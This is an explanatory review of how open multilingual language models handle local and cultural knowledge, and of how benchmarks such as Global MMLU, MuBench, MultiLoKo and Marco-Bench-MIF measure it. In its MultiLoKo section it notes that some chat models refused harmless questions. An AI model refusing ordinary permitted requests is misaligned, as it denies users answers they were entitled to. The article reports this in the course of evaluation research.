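# Cultural and Local Knowledge Gaps in Open Multilingual Language Models

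## What the gap is and why it is hard to measure

A large language model is a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word, which lets it answer questions. Current models write fluently in dozens of languages, but many are much weaker on the laws, schools, customs and history of the places where people speak them. Open models, which anyone can download, are often weaker on these subjects than the best commercial ones.

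*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) reports that when models were asked in Spanish for the national emergency phone number, they answered 911. That is the right number in Mexico, but people in Spain dial 112, and nothing in the wording of the reply would warn a user in Madrid.

Most such errors waste time or money. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) cites accountants who had to correct AI-written advice that applied US tax rules to Canadians, and a guide to British employment disputes which warns that general chatbots apply foreign law and miss tribunal deadlines. A parent who gets another country's school calendar may turn up on the wrong day or miss an enrolment date. An error about a ritual, such as what a guest should bring to a funeral, is more likely to cause offence, and there may be no official page to check. It is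 unclear how often people act on such answers, since Wang and Suresh inferred the harm from what models wrote and did not follow any users.

### Open and closed models

Training sets the billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how a model responds to an input. The developer of an open-weight model publishes these numbers, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. A closed model, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, is available only through its developer's service. The term "open-source" fits only the few open-weight models whose developers also release the training data and code, though people often use it for all of them. OLMo, which was built mainly for research, is open-source in the stricter sense. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied only OLMo, largely because few developers document their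 training text and release intermediate versions of the model.

Companies in the United States and China make most of the strongest models, so everyone else has to either pay for access to one or adapt an open one. The usual argument for open weights is that users can adapt them. Omar Sultan Al Olama, a minister of the United Arab Emirates, told eTrade for all that his country was looking at how to customise its Falcon model for governments that "do not have the ability to build their own large model". A ministry or hospital that runs a model on its own machines also need not send citizens' questions abroad. It pays no fee per question to a foreign supplier, although it has to buy and run the hardware. It also controls which version it uses, whereas the provider of a closed service can change the model or, as Wang and Suresh point out, add instructions and filters that customers cannot see.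 But anyone who builds on open weights also inherits the gaps in the model's knowledge.

### How a model comes to know a local fact

Open multilingual models are trained mostly on web text. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, copies billions of pages, and other groups filter the copies into training collections. One of these, FineWeb, holds over 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English. Its multilingual companion, FineWeb-2, holds over 3 trillion words divided among 1,868 combinations of language and script, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026).

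Languages are unevenly represented on the web. On 15 August 2026, English was the language of 49.5% of websites, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). Danish, with about six million speakers, had 0.4%, while Bengali, with well over 200 million, had 0.1%. The English figure is disputed. In *1st MECILDI runs 4/2026* (2026), OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, puts English at 22% of web pages across the million most visited sites. It argues in *MAIN PROJECT-ENGLISH@WEB* that counting sites instead of pages inflates English's share, because many sites carry several languages.

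For training, though, the composition of the crawl matters more than that of the web, and the English share of the crawl is closer to the higher estimate. *M-GATE* (2026) puts English at 41.06% of pages in a Common Crawl collection from early 2026, but warns that automatic language detection probably undercounts some languages in non-Latin scripts. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares languages' shares of pages with their shares of the world's speakers. The last column below is the page share divided by the speaker share.

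| Language | Common Crawl pages (%) | World's speakers (%) | Pages relative to speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1 | 18.5 | 2.3 |
| German | 5.7 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Spanish | 4.4 | 6.8 | 0.6 |
| Chinese | 5.6 | 14.3 | 0.4 |
| Arabic | 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.2 |

Developers then choose their own mixture, which can be more skewed toward English than the crawl. Wang and Suresh note that only about 8% of the training tokens for Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, were non-English. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the older mC4 collection had 2.7 trillion tokens of English and 600,000 of Javanese, a language with tens of millions of speakers. The English text also favors some places over others. The same review describes mC4's English counterpart as heavy with Wikipedia articles, patents and American news.

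During pretraining, the first stage of training, the model adjusts its parameters to predict each next token in this text. It learns a fact when the words that express it often appear together. Liu and colleagues could check this directly because OLMo's training text is public. They took 1,197 facts in 12 languages, counted the documents in which both halves of each fact appeared (France and Paris, for instance), and tested whether the model could complete the fact. Across all the languages, the logarithm of that count correlated at 0.93 with the chance of a correct answer. The model also correctly completed some facts that were rare in another language because they were common in its English training text. This happened mostly with names, and more widely in languages that share the Latin alphabet.

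A correlation of this kind does not show what would happen without the local text. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*. They gave a small English model continued pretraining (further training on new text) on some 60 billion tokens of Persian. In one version, they first deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned any of the 437 subjects they meant to ask about. Accuracy on five-option questions in Persian fell from 46.6% to 32.4%, but was 47.2% when they instead deleted a similar amount of unrelated text. The English model with no Persian training scored 26.0%. Deleting the sentences about those subjects therefore removed 14 of the roughly 21 points that Persian training had added, even though the English text about the same subjects was still in the training data.

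The model did worst on facts about the Persian-speaking world. Their subjects had a median of 284 mentions in the English training text, while globally famous subjects had 196,000, about 690 times as many. The two groups were about equally common in the Persian text. After the deletions, the model could repeat in Persian 41.5% of the general facts it had got right in English, but only 25.0% of the Persian-related ones. The second figure is less reliable because it rests on only about 24 facts. The model had got just 21.1% of the 114 Persian-related facts right in English, which is close to blind guessing, so many of those 24 were probably lucky guesses. The simplest explanation, which Oji and colleagues also offer, is that the model had very little English knowledge of these subjects to carry over. The experiment covers only one pair of languages, with different scripts, and a model of 572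 million parameters, which is small by current standards. It still gives a reason to expect trouble with facts that appear mainly in local-language sources, which the INCLUDE-2.0 benchmark calls region-embedded.

In post-training, the last stage, developers show the model example answers and reward the replies that people or automatic graders prefer, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. This stage uses far less text than pretraining, and for local knowledge it probably mainly changes which of several possible answers the model gives. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared models before and after post-training and found that the assistants tended to list more answers to each question. The added answers often included the American one, even when the question was in another language.

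### Why the model gets it wrong

The answer 911 could have any of three causes. The model's Spanish may be weak, so that it misreads the question or cannot express a fact it has learned. It may not have learned that Spain's emergency number is 112, because the two rarely appeared together in its training text. Or it may have learned the number but default to another country's because the question named no country.

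A tester can partly distinguish these causes by asking again. If the model answers 112 once the question says "in Spain", it had the fact, and a bad default caused the error. If it still fails in Spanish but succeeds in English, either its Spanish is weak or it cannot retrieve in Spanish something it learned in English. (The Persian experiment suggests that the second problem can persist even in a model trained on a lot of Persian text.) If it fails in both languages with the country named, the fact is probably missing. More Spanish text of any kind might fix weak Spanish, but a missing fact requires text that contains it, and a bad default may only require the model to ask where the user lives.

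A model's default assumption about a user's country is hard to score because it is often right for some users. Wang and Suresh gave seven models 60 short prompts about public rules and services, in English and in Chinese, without naming a country. When told to give a single answer, the models assumed American rules in 74.5% of replies to English prompts and China's rules in 53.3% of replies to Chinese prompts. Assuming China's rules works for a user in Shanghai but not for a Chinese speaker filing taxes in Toronto. A test that infers the user's location from the language of the question will mark the reply as correct in both cases.

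Model size complicates any comparison of open and closed models. A model with more parameters can usually store more facts, including rare ones, and researchers tend to test the open models that fit on their own machines. Wang and Suresh's selection is typical. The three open-weight models they ran themselves had 8 or 9 billion parameters. They used a much larger DeepSeek model through the developer's service because it was too large for their hardware. The closed models came from companies that do not publish parameter counts. If small open models do worse than closed ones in a study like this, the reason could be their training data or their size, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone. A fairer study would test open models of several sizes, including the largest.

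### What a test question measures

The wording of a question and its country of origin also affect the result. A translated question is first written in another language, usually English, and keeps its original content. An American exam question about the US Senate is still about the US Senate in Swahili, so the score reflects both command of Swahili and knowledge of America. Global MMLU, a translated exam, labels questions that depend on a particular culture, region or dialect as culturally sensitive. A localised question is a translation with names, places and conventions changed to fit the target country. A native question is originally written in the local language, from local sources.

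One word can move a question from the first type towards the second. Mor-Lan and colleagues told their translators to use the general Hebrew word for "parliament" and avoid "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament, because it would have revealed which country was meant. They wanted the ambiguity because they were studying defaults, whereas someone testing knowledge of Israeli politics would want "Knesset". Translation can also damage a question. Oji and colleagues had a native speaker write their Persian test sentences from scratch because machine translation introduces errors of grammar and meaning, which may make a model fail for reasons unrelated to the fact being tested.

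The form of the answer also affects what a test can measure. Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but a model may recognise an answer it could not have produced. They also hide a model's defaults, because the options indicate what kind of answer is expected. Short-answer questions avoid both problems but are harder to grade. Mor-Lan and colleagues used another language model as the grader and found that it agreed with human judgement in 92% of a sample of 80 cases. This is good agreement, but a difference of a few points between two models could still be partly due to the grader.

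Multiple choice also rewards guessing. With four options, a model that knows nothing should score about 25%, the chance level. Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest. Its accuracy is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. Solving for *k*, with accuracy in per cent, gives

chance-corrected score = (accuracy − 25) / 75

An accuracy of 70% becomes (70 − 25)/75 = 0.60, so the model can answer about 60% of the questions without guessing. An accuracy of 55% becomes 0.40. A raw gap of 15 points between two models is therefore a gap of 20 points in estimated knowledge. A raw score of 30%, which might look like weak knowledge of the subject, becomes less than 7%.

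The formula assumes that models guess blindly, but they rarely do. The Persian experiment used five options per question, so chance was 20%. On the same facts, the model trained on the full Persian text scored 46.6% when the wrong options were close to the right one and 61.6% when they were random. Random options are easier because a model can match a Persian-sounding name to the only Iranian city on the list without knowing anything about the person. Even the English model with no Persian training beat chance, scoring 26.0% with close options and 31.4% with random ones. Under the five-option version of the correction, (accuracy − 20)/80, those scores would count as knowing 7.5% and 14% of the answers.

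## Global MMLU: dividing a translated exam by cultural content

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is an English multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). Students collected its 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, including practice material for American exams. Some of the "professional psychology" questions come from practice papers for the licensing exam for psychologists in the United States and Canada. The "high school psychology" questions resemble those in Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take for college credit.

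MMLU became a standard measure of English-language models, and translating it was a cheap way to extend it to other languages. All the versions share the same questions and answer key, so a developer can compare a Swahili score with a German one without writing new questions. According to *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024), the most widely used translation was made by ChatGPT and covered 26 languages. OpenAI later released MMMLU, a set of professional translations into 14 languages. Translation does not change what the questions are about, and Singh and colleagues wanted to know how many of them depend on knowledge of a particular place.

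### How the annotators labelled the questions

The team drew 50 questions at random from each subject, 2,850 in all, and asked 200 professional and volunteer annotators to read them in English and judge whether a correct answer required any of three kinds of knowledge. Cultural knowledge covers customs, beliefs and art, such as the meaning of the coloured powder at the Hindu festival of Holi. Geographic knowledge covers a region's landmarks, history, laws and units of measurement. Dialect knowledge covers regional English, such as "boot" for the trunk of a car. For culture and geography, the annotators also chose the relevant culture or region from a list.

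At least three people, and usually more, read each question. A tag counted if at least half of them applied it. Questions with any of the three tags were classed as culturally sensitive, and the rest as culturally agnostic. One sensitive question asks which of four statements does not describe voting behaviour in the United States. An agnostic one asks about errors in the quality control of ball bearings.

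The label covers more than what people usually call local knowledge. The guidelines classed philosophical concepts and logical fallacies as cultural, so a question about David Hume's view of practical reason is labelled sensitive. Every sampled question in the Moral Scenarios subject received the label because the subject's instructions require judgements by "moral standards in the US". Annotators also disagreed most on this subject, but the final labels don't show that because of the half-or-more rule.

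Singh and colleagues labelled only the English text and copied the labels to the translations, so some labels do not fit the translated questions. For example, one question about opportunity costs is labelled sensitive because it calls a family business "Mom & Pop". The economics is the same everywhere, and a translator who writes "family business" removes the difficulty, but the translated question keeps the label. Such cases are rare, since only 0.5% of the sensitive questions needed dialect knowledge alone.

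### What the sensitive questions are about

The annotators found 792 sensitive questions, or 28% of the sample. Of the culture tags, 86.5% were Western. South Asian culture came next with 4%, and African culture had 1.1%. Of the questions that needed geographic knowledge, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe, which makes 84.9% together. (These shares leave out questions with more than one culture or region.)

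Most of the Western material is American. The United States accounted for 89.6% of the North American tags, and so for roughly 58% of all the geographic questions. It also accounted for 73.9% of the questions on Western culture, followed by the United Kingdom with 8%.

Other parts of the world have too few questions for a meaningful score. Within Latin American culture, Bolivia and Mexico each have a third of the tags, and Honduras and Peru each have a sixth, which suggests a total of about six questions.

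### How the team made 42 versions

The full Global MMLU dataset contains about 14,000 questions in each of 42 languages, including English, though only the 2,850 sampled questions have labels. Singh and colleagues first translated the English text with Google Translate. They avoided language models for this step because models tend to favour text they have generated, which could have distorted the scores.

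Paid professionals then corrected the Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish versions, and volunteers edited 11 others, including Amharic, Persian and Ukrainian. For ten more languages, Global MMLU uses OpenAI's human translations. The remaining 16 versions are unedited machine translations. The volunteers changed an average of only 362 questions per language, so most of the text in their 11 versions is still Google's machine translation.

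The translation method affected scores differently across languages. On the sensitive questions in French, models generally did better with human translations. In Yoruba, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better with the machine translation. Singh and colleagues suggest that models learn languages like Yoruba largely from machine-translated text, so a machine-translated test resembles their training data. If that is right, scores on the unedited versions in languages such as Hausa and Shona may overstate how well models handle text written by speakers of those languages.

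### How the rankings changed

Singh and colleagues tested 14 models from 2024, twelve open-weight and two closed. Developers have since replaced all of them, so the scores are out of date, but the method is still in use. In each language, the team ranked the models on all 2,850 labelled questions and then on each subset, and counted how many models changed rank and by how many places in total. On the sensitive questions, an average of 5.7 models changed rank, by a total of 7.3 places, compared with an average of 3.4 models and 3.7 places on the agnostic questions.

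A model that changed rank on the sensitive questions moved only about 1.3 places on average, so it usually swapped with a neighbour.

Some of the difference between the subsets would appear even if the labels were random. The agnostic questions make up 72% of the set behind the reference ranking, so a ranking on those questions alone will tend to stay close to it. The sensitive questions make up only 28%, and scores on a smaller subset are also noisier. For a model that gets 65% of answers right, the standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) is about 1.7 percentage points on 792 questions and 1.1 on 2,058. Errors of this size can reorder models with similar scores. A fairer test would draw many random sets of 792 questions and check whether the sensitive set changes the rankings more than the random sets do. The real difference may be slight, since Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues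 (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, found nearly the same ranking of 29 models on both subsets.

Model rankings changed most in languages with plenty of training text, where an average of 6.8 models changed rank on the culturally sensitive questions and 3.3 on the culturally agnostic ones. In languages with little text, such as Hausa and Nepali, the averages were 3.7 and 3.3. A model's rank in these languages may depend mostly on how well it handles the language, whatever the question is about.

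Among the open models, the larger ones scored higher on both subsets. The rank changes in the table are averages per model.

| Open-weight models | Accuracy, agnostic (%) | Accuracy, sensitive (%) | Rank change, agnostic | Rank change, sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (7–12 billion parameters) | 51.3 | 54.8 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Mid-size (27–34 billion) | 59.1 | 61.7 | 0.33 | 1.97 |
| Large (70–104 billion) | 61.6 | 66.8 | 0.21 | 0.67 |

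The mid-size models moved most. Singh and colleagues attribute the small models' stability to weak results on both subsets, and the large group contained only two models.

The closed models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, outscored the smaller open ones, but by less on the culturally sensitive questions. The narrower gap does not show that the open models were relatively good at culture, because the closed models' sizes are unknown and the two groups were tested differently. The team scored the open models by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, while the closed models had to write out their choice. Singh and colleagues warn against comparing the two groups directly.

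In Chinese, 12 of the 14 models changed rank on the culturally sensitive questions. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, fell three places, while Command R+, from the Canadian company Cohere, rose two. (Cohere's research arm also led the Global MMLU project.) Despite the label "culturally sensitive", these were mostly questions about the United States translated into Chinese, and Qwen also fell three places in French, German, Hindi and Spanish, so its drop in Chinese doesn't show that it is weak on Chinese culture.

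### What the sensitive subset measures

A high score on the sensitive subset in Hindi is therefore mainly evidence that a model can use its knowledge of America in Hindi. It is very weak evidence that the model knows about Indian law or schools. In the conference version of *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the dataset keeps the original English-centred questions and adds none about other cultures, so researchers who need local questions have to find them elsewhere. For example, *The Masked Advantage*, a 2026 study of 13 languages, takes its agnostic questions from Global MMLU but its cultural ones from regional exams.

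American content can also be inappropriate for the people a test is meant to serve. For *Towards Inclusive Arabic LLMs*, eleven experts reviewed more than 2,500 questions from an Arabic version of MMLU and found serious cultural mismatches, especially on religion and morality. Doing well on the Arabic Moral Scenarios questions shows that a model can predict American moral judgements, which is a poor measure of an assistant for Arabic speakers.

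A separate problem is that the two subsets cover different subjects. Singh and colleagues give this breakdown:

| Subject group | Sensitive questions | Agnostic questions | Share of sensitive subset (%) | Share of agnostic subset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 442 | 208 | 55.8 | 10.1 |
| Social sciences | 208 | 392 | 26.3 | 19.1 |
| STEM (science, technology, engineering, mathematics) | 23 | 927 | 2.9 | 45.0 |
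| Medical | 19 | 331 | 2.4 | 16.1 |
| Business | 36 | 164 | 4.5 | 8.0 |
| Other | 64 | 36 | 8.1 | 1.8 |

Any difference between a model's two scores could therefore come from the subjects it is good at. An invented exam with only history and physics shows how large this effect can be. It has 100 sensitive questions, 95 on history and 5 on physics, and 100 agnostic ones, 18 on history and 82 on physics, matching the real proportions of humanities to STEM in the two subsets. Model A answers 80% of history questions and 60% of physics questions correctly, and Model B answers 60% of history questions and 80% of physics questions correctly. Within each subject, each model's accuracy is the same on sensitive and agnostic questions.

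Model A's expected score on the sensitive questions is 0.80 × 95 + 0.60 × 5 = 79. On the agnostic questions it is 0.80 × 18 + 0.60 × 82, or about 64. The last column below gives the results if each subset contains 50 questions on each subject.

| Model | Sensitive score (%) | Agnostic score (%) | Either score with equal subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (better at history) | 79 | 64 | 70 |
| B (better at physics) | 61 | 76 | 70 |

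Model A leads by 18 points on the sensitive questions because it answers history questions better, not because it has more cultural knowledge. With equal numbers of questions on each subject, its apparent cultural strength disappears. The mix of subjects could also explain Qwen's fall in five languages, if more of its correct answers came from science and mathematics.

The results show signs of this effect. On the full subsets, models scored higher on the sensitive questions (see the table of model sizes). Singh and colleagues attribute this to the subject mix, since models generally did better in the humanities and social sciences than in STEM and medicine. They also built a smaller set, Global MMLU Lite, with 200 sensitive and 200 agnostic questions per language. They dropped subjects with only one kind of question and, where possible, took five of each kind from every other subject. On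 this set, models scored lower on the sensitive questions.

Lite is therefore the better choice for comparing the two scores, and Cohere's *Global MMLU* page now offers it in 23 languages. But balancing the subjects does not make the content any less American, and a gain on the sensitive half can still have causes unrelated to culture. *The Art of Asking* (2025) reports such a case, from tests on 200 questions of each kind in English, German and Spanish. A model trained with plain translated prompts scored 60.5% on the sensitive questions. Adapting the prompts culturally raised this to 67.0%, but making them more difficult instead raised it almost as much, to 66.6%.

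### MuBench: removing the sensitive questions

Global MMLU keeps culturally sensitive questions and labels them, so users can report results on either subset. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to remove such questions in *MUBENCH*. MuBench translates twelve English tests, including MMLU, into 61 languages. GPT-4o translated the questions and checked each translation for cultural problems.

The check used a narrower definition than Global MMLU's. GPT-4o was prompted to flag a question only if its cultural background would "definitively cause the meaning or correct answer to change" in the target language. By that standard, a question about the US Senate can stay, because its answer is the same in Swahili. In practice, GPT-4o often flagged questions merely because they mentioned religion or a particular region, or made an obscure cultural reference.

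Human reviewers rarely agreed with GPT-4o's flags. Han and colleagues had people judge samples in 16 languages by the same criteria, and in eight of those languages the reviewers confirmed fewer than 10% of the flags. The rate ranged from 1.3% in Vietnamese to 54% in Chinese. In Dutch, the reviewers considered 23% of the flagged questions and 23% of the unflagged ones sensitive, so the flags there were no better than random selection. Han and colleagues still removed all the flagged questions, arguing that this would reduce the tests' Western slant.

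The filter probably left much of that slant in place. GPT-4o flagged only about 2% of the translated MMLU questions. Han and colleagues wanted every language to have identical questions, so they removed a question from all 61 languages if it was flagged in any one of them. Together with the questions they dropped for poor translation, this shrank MMLU by only 12%, from about 14,300 questions per language to 12,600. Global MMLU's annotators had judged 28% of their sample to be culturally sensitive. If that share holds for the whole exam, more than half of the sensitive questions are still in MuBench, which doesn't label them.

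## MultiLoKo and Marco-Bench-MIF: the same test in local and translated form

Every question in Global MMLU was first written in English, so the dataset cannot show how a model would do on locally written questions. Comparing translated and local questions requires both kinds in the same language, scored the same way. *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025, Meta) makes this comparison for factual knowledge in 31 languages. *Marco-Bench-MIF* (Zeng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025, Alibaba) compares localised and machine-translated instructions. Developers have since replaced the models tested in both studies, so the scores reflect the models available in early 2025.

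### How Meta built MultiLoKo

For each language, Hupkes and Bogoychev took the 6,000 Wikipedia pages visited most between 2016 and 2021 and sampled passages of about 3,000 characters. Annotators rated each topic from 1 (most local) to 5 (least local). A small town's radio station would get a 1, a regional dish a 2, a politician known only within one country a 3, and Cristiano Ronaldo a 5. The team discarded topics rated above 3.

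Native speakers then wrote questions about the passages. Each question had to make sense without the article and have one short answer that would not change over time. To make the questions harder, the writers had to combine information from different parts of the passage. In a pilot, the questions in some languages were mostly numerical puzzles, so the team capped those at 10%.

Reviewers from a separate company checked the questions. Two more people then answered each question with the passage in front of them, and the team dropped any question where either disputed the original answer. This left 500 questions per language, or 15,500 in all.

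Finally, human translators translated all the non-English questions into English and the English questions into the other 30 languages. A second set of translations, covering the same questions, was made with Google Translate. Bengali, for example, has 500 questions on Bengali topics, which also exist in English, and 500 questions translated from the English set.

MultiLoKo reserves half the questions in each language, those from the less visited pages, for a hidden test. The results below come from the other half, which was slightly easier. Models averaged 24% on it and 21% on the hidden half.

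Most developers train on Wikipedia, the source of the questions, and Hupkes and Bogoychev warn that a developer could raise a model's score by training on more of it. They also did not separate countries that share a language. The Spanish questions probably cover several countries, so a good Spanish score is weak evidence of knowledge about Spain in particular.

### The four measures

An answer counts as correct only if it matches an accepted answer word for word, after the scoring program has removed capitals and punctuation. For a given language, let *N* be the percentage of native questions a model gets right in that language. Let *E* be its score on the same questions in human English translation, and *T* its score on the English questions that people translated into that language. The four measures are then:

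average score = mean of *N* over all 31 languages

gap = highest *N* − lowest *N*

mother tongue effect = *N* − *E*

locality effect = *N* − *T*

A positive mother tongue effect means that the model did better when asked in the original language than in English. A positive locality effect means that a translated test would have underestimated the model in that language. (One passage in *MultiLoKo* describes the sign the other way round, but only this version fits the finding, discussed below, that models rank the same on both kinds of question.)

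Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 26.89% over the 31 languages but only 4.8% in English, so its average over the other 30 was (31 × 26.89 − 4.8)/30, or about 27.6%. Its average mother tongue effect was 24.18 points, which implies a score of about 3.4% on the same questions in English.

When asked in English, Claude wrote out long reasoning instead of a bare answer, and the scoring program could not extract the answer. The result did not reflect a loss of knowledge, so Hupkes and Bogoychev left Claude out of their analysis of transfer between languages.

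### Open and closed models on local questions

The team tested both base models, which have only been pretrained, and chat models, which have also been post-trained. The two effects in the table are averages over the 30 non-English languages.

| Model | Version | Average score (%) | Gap | Mother tongue effect | Locality effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Closed** | | | | | |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | chat | 34.4 | 34.8 | 6.1 | 0.4 |
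| GPT-4o | chat | 34.0 | 48.8 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | chat | 26.9 | 47.6 | 24.2 | 0.8 |
| **Open-weight** | | | | | |
| Llama 3.1 405B | base | 34.3 | 39.2 | 6.4 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | chat | 27.7 | 40.8 | 4.0 | −1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | base | 26.9 | 28.8 | 2.7 | −0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | chat | 21.7 | 42.4 | 0.5 | −3.3 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | base | 21.6 | 43.6 | −2.2 | −0.7 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | chat | 10.1 | 39.2 | −5.4 | −0.5 |
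| Qwen 2.5 72B | base | 19.7 | 28.4 | 2.5 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | chat | 2.5 | 8.0 | −1.5 | 0.4 |

GPT-4o's gap of 48.8 points means that, out of 250 questions per language, it answered 122 more correctly in its best language than in its worst. A small gap can also mean that a model does poorly in almost every language, as is the case for Qwen's chat model, which has the smallest gap.

The largest open model, Llama 405B, matched the best closed models only in its base version, which was given five sample questions with answers in its prompt. These samples showed the answer format needed for scoring, and the chat models were given none. The chat version of Llama 405B scored 27.7%, six or seven points below Gemini and GPT-4o and slightly above Claude. Qwen scored 19.7% in its base version and 2.5% in its chat version, a far larger drop than any plausible loss of knowledge would cause. Some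 chat models refused harmless questions or replied in full sentences, so the comparison of open and closed models partly measures whether they answer in the right format. Size also mattered, as the 405B base version of Llama beat the 70B one by 7.4 points.

Newer open-weight models do better. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports MultiLoKo scores for three base models from the Chinese company DeepSeek: 38.7% for V3.2, 42.2% for V4-Flash and 51.1% for V4-Pro. DeepSeek used its own test setup, so its figures are not strictly comparable with Meta's. V4-Flash beat V3.2 with fewer than half as many parameters (284 billion against 671 billion), which suggests that training data can make up for size. DeepSeek says it collected more multilingual data for V4 to capture rarer knowledge from different cultures. On OpenAI's translated MMLU, the same models scored 87.9%, 88.8% and 90.3%, so V4-Pro led V3.2 by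 only 2.4 points, compared with 12.4 on MultiLoKo.

### Asking in the original language or in English

Excluding Claude, seven of the ten models did better on average when asked in the original language. This is a little surprising, since models are generally stronger in English. Hupkes and Bogoychev conclude that knowledge learned in one language does not carry over well to another.

They also counted how often a model that got a question right in at least one of the two languages got it right in both. Gemini did so 46% of the time, and its average scores were about 34% in the original language and 28% in English. These figures imply that out of 100 local questions, Gemini got about 20 right in both languages, 14 or 15 only in the original language and 8 or 9 only in English. It could therefore answer about 43 correctly in at least one language, but a user who asked in the local language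 would get only 34 correct answers.

Some of the mismatches may be spelling differences. Bengali and Russian names often have several spellings in Latin letters, and exact matching rejects any that the annotators did not list.

Asking the same questions in both languages also helps separate weak language skills from missing facts. Averaged over all the models, Bengali was the 26th easiest language when the questions were in Bengali, but the 4th easiest when the same questions were in English. Hindi went from 14th to 5th. The models evidently had many of these facts, and their weak Bengali and Hindi probably kept them from answering. Most languages moved only a few places. Persian, Khmer and Malay seem to have been hard both ways, probably because the models lacked the facts or because the questions were harder. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) later made the same comparison with exam questions in 91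 languages.

### Local questions or translated ones

The average locality effects in the table are close to zero because large differences between languages cancel out. GPT-4o scored 22 points lower on local questions than on translated English ones in one language, and 14 points higher in another. The difference ranged from −21 to +15 for Gemini and from −13 to +17 for the Llama 405B base model.

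Chance explains some of this. For a model that gets 34% of answers right, the standard error on 250 questions is about 3 points, and about 4.2 points for the difference between two such scores. Across 30 languages, a few differences of 8 or 9 points would appear even if local and translated questions were equally hard. A 22-point difference is more than five standard errors, so chance does not plausibly explain it.

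The difficulty ranking of languages also differs between the two kinds of question. The rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.54 for Gemini and 0.64 for GPT-4o, where 1 would mean identical orderings and 0 no relation. A team that used translated questions to decide which languages needed more training data could easily choose the wrong ones.

The ranking of the models, by contrast, did not change. Hupkes and Bogoychev conclude that translated tests may be good enough for comparing models on average. That is reasonable for models this far apart, but the unchanged ranking is weak evidence that the two tests measure the same thing because, as Thellmann and colleagues point out, strong models tend to score well on any benchmark.

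The locality effect cannot measure how much local knowledge a model lacks, because the local and translated questions are different questions written by different people. Tagalog, a language of the Philippines, was the second-easiest of the 31 languages, ahead of many with far more training text. Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that the Tagalog writers asked easier questions. A fairer comparison would match the two sets for difficulty, for example by checking how many people in each country can answer them.

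### What machine translation did to the scores

MultiLoKo has human and machine translations of the same questions, which makes it possible to isolate the effect of machine translation. Every model scored lower on average with Google Translate's version than with the human one. GPT-4o lost 4.5 points, Gemini 4.4 and the Llama 405B base model 5.8, the largest drop. In individual languages, some models lost as many as 22 points, but almost every model did better with machine translation in at least one language. Average scores across the models rose in Russian, Swedish and Urdu.

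The model rankings barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.97 and three swaps between neighbouring models whose scores were too close to separate. The language rankings changed more, with a correlation of 0.88. Hupkes and Bogoychev think the lower scores come mainly from bad translations that leave some questions unanswerable. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) later found support for this in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, where translation errors were associated with lower accuracy even after accounting for whether a model could answer the English original.

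Translations by language models may have the opposite problem and make a test too easy. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) compared accuracy in English with accuracy on translated versions of many tests. Models lost 4.1 points on human translations and 5.3 on machine translations supplied by the tests' creators, but only 0.6 on new translations by a language model. These three groups covered different tasks and languages, so the study also gave 25 models the same questions in human and language-model translation, and found that translation still accounted for part of the difference. This is probably because language models stay close to the English wording, which makes the text easier for other models than what a person would write. A test translated this way could hide how much worse a model is in Thai than in English.

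Higher scores on a new translation therefore don't necessarily mean that the translation is better. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) reports that small open models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 8B, did better on its improved automatic translations than on existing ones, and treats this as evidence of better quality. The higher scores may well reflect better quality, but wording closer to English would also raise them. Comparing results with people's preferences is a more independent check. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) found that model rankings on Global MMLU, which uses some human translation, agreed better with users' votes on the Chatbot Arena website than rankings on machine-translated MMLU did.

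### Marco-Bench-MIF: localising an instruction

Marco-Bench-MIF covers 30 languages. It adapts IFEval, an English test of 541 prompts with instructions a program can check, such as "write exactly three bullet points". For Arabic, Spanish, Malay, Yoruba and Chinese, Zeng and colleagues made both a machine-translated version and a localised one to compare them.

To localise a prompt, the team had professional translators correct Google's translation. A language model then replaced foreign names and places, moved the task to a familiar setting and rephrased it in the style of the target language, while keeping the checkable instruction. Three language models voted on the result, and if most rejected it, a person reviewed it again.

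In an example from Zeng and colleagues, an English prompt asks for a short story about a child celebrating Thanksgiving with their family. The Indian version changes the festival to Diwali and adds a request to include the rituals of lighting diyas (small oil lamps) and sharing sweets.

Other changes repair instructions that make no sense after translation. Chinese has no capital letters, so a model writing in Chinese cannot follow an instruction to use them. A prompt that requires the word "sneaker" at least ten times needs a translated keyword that the checking program will recognise.

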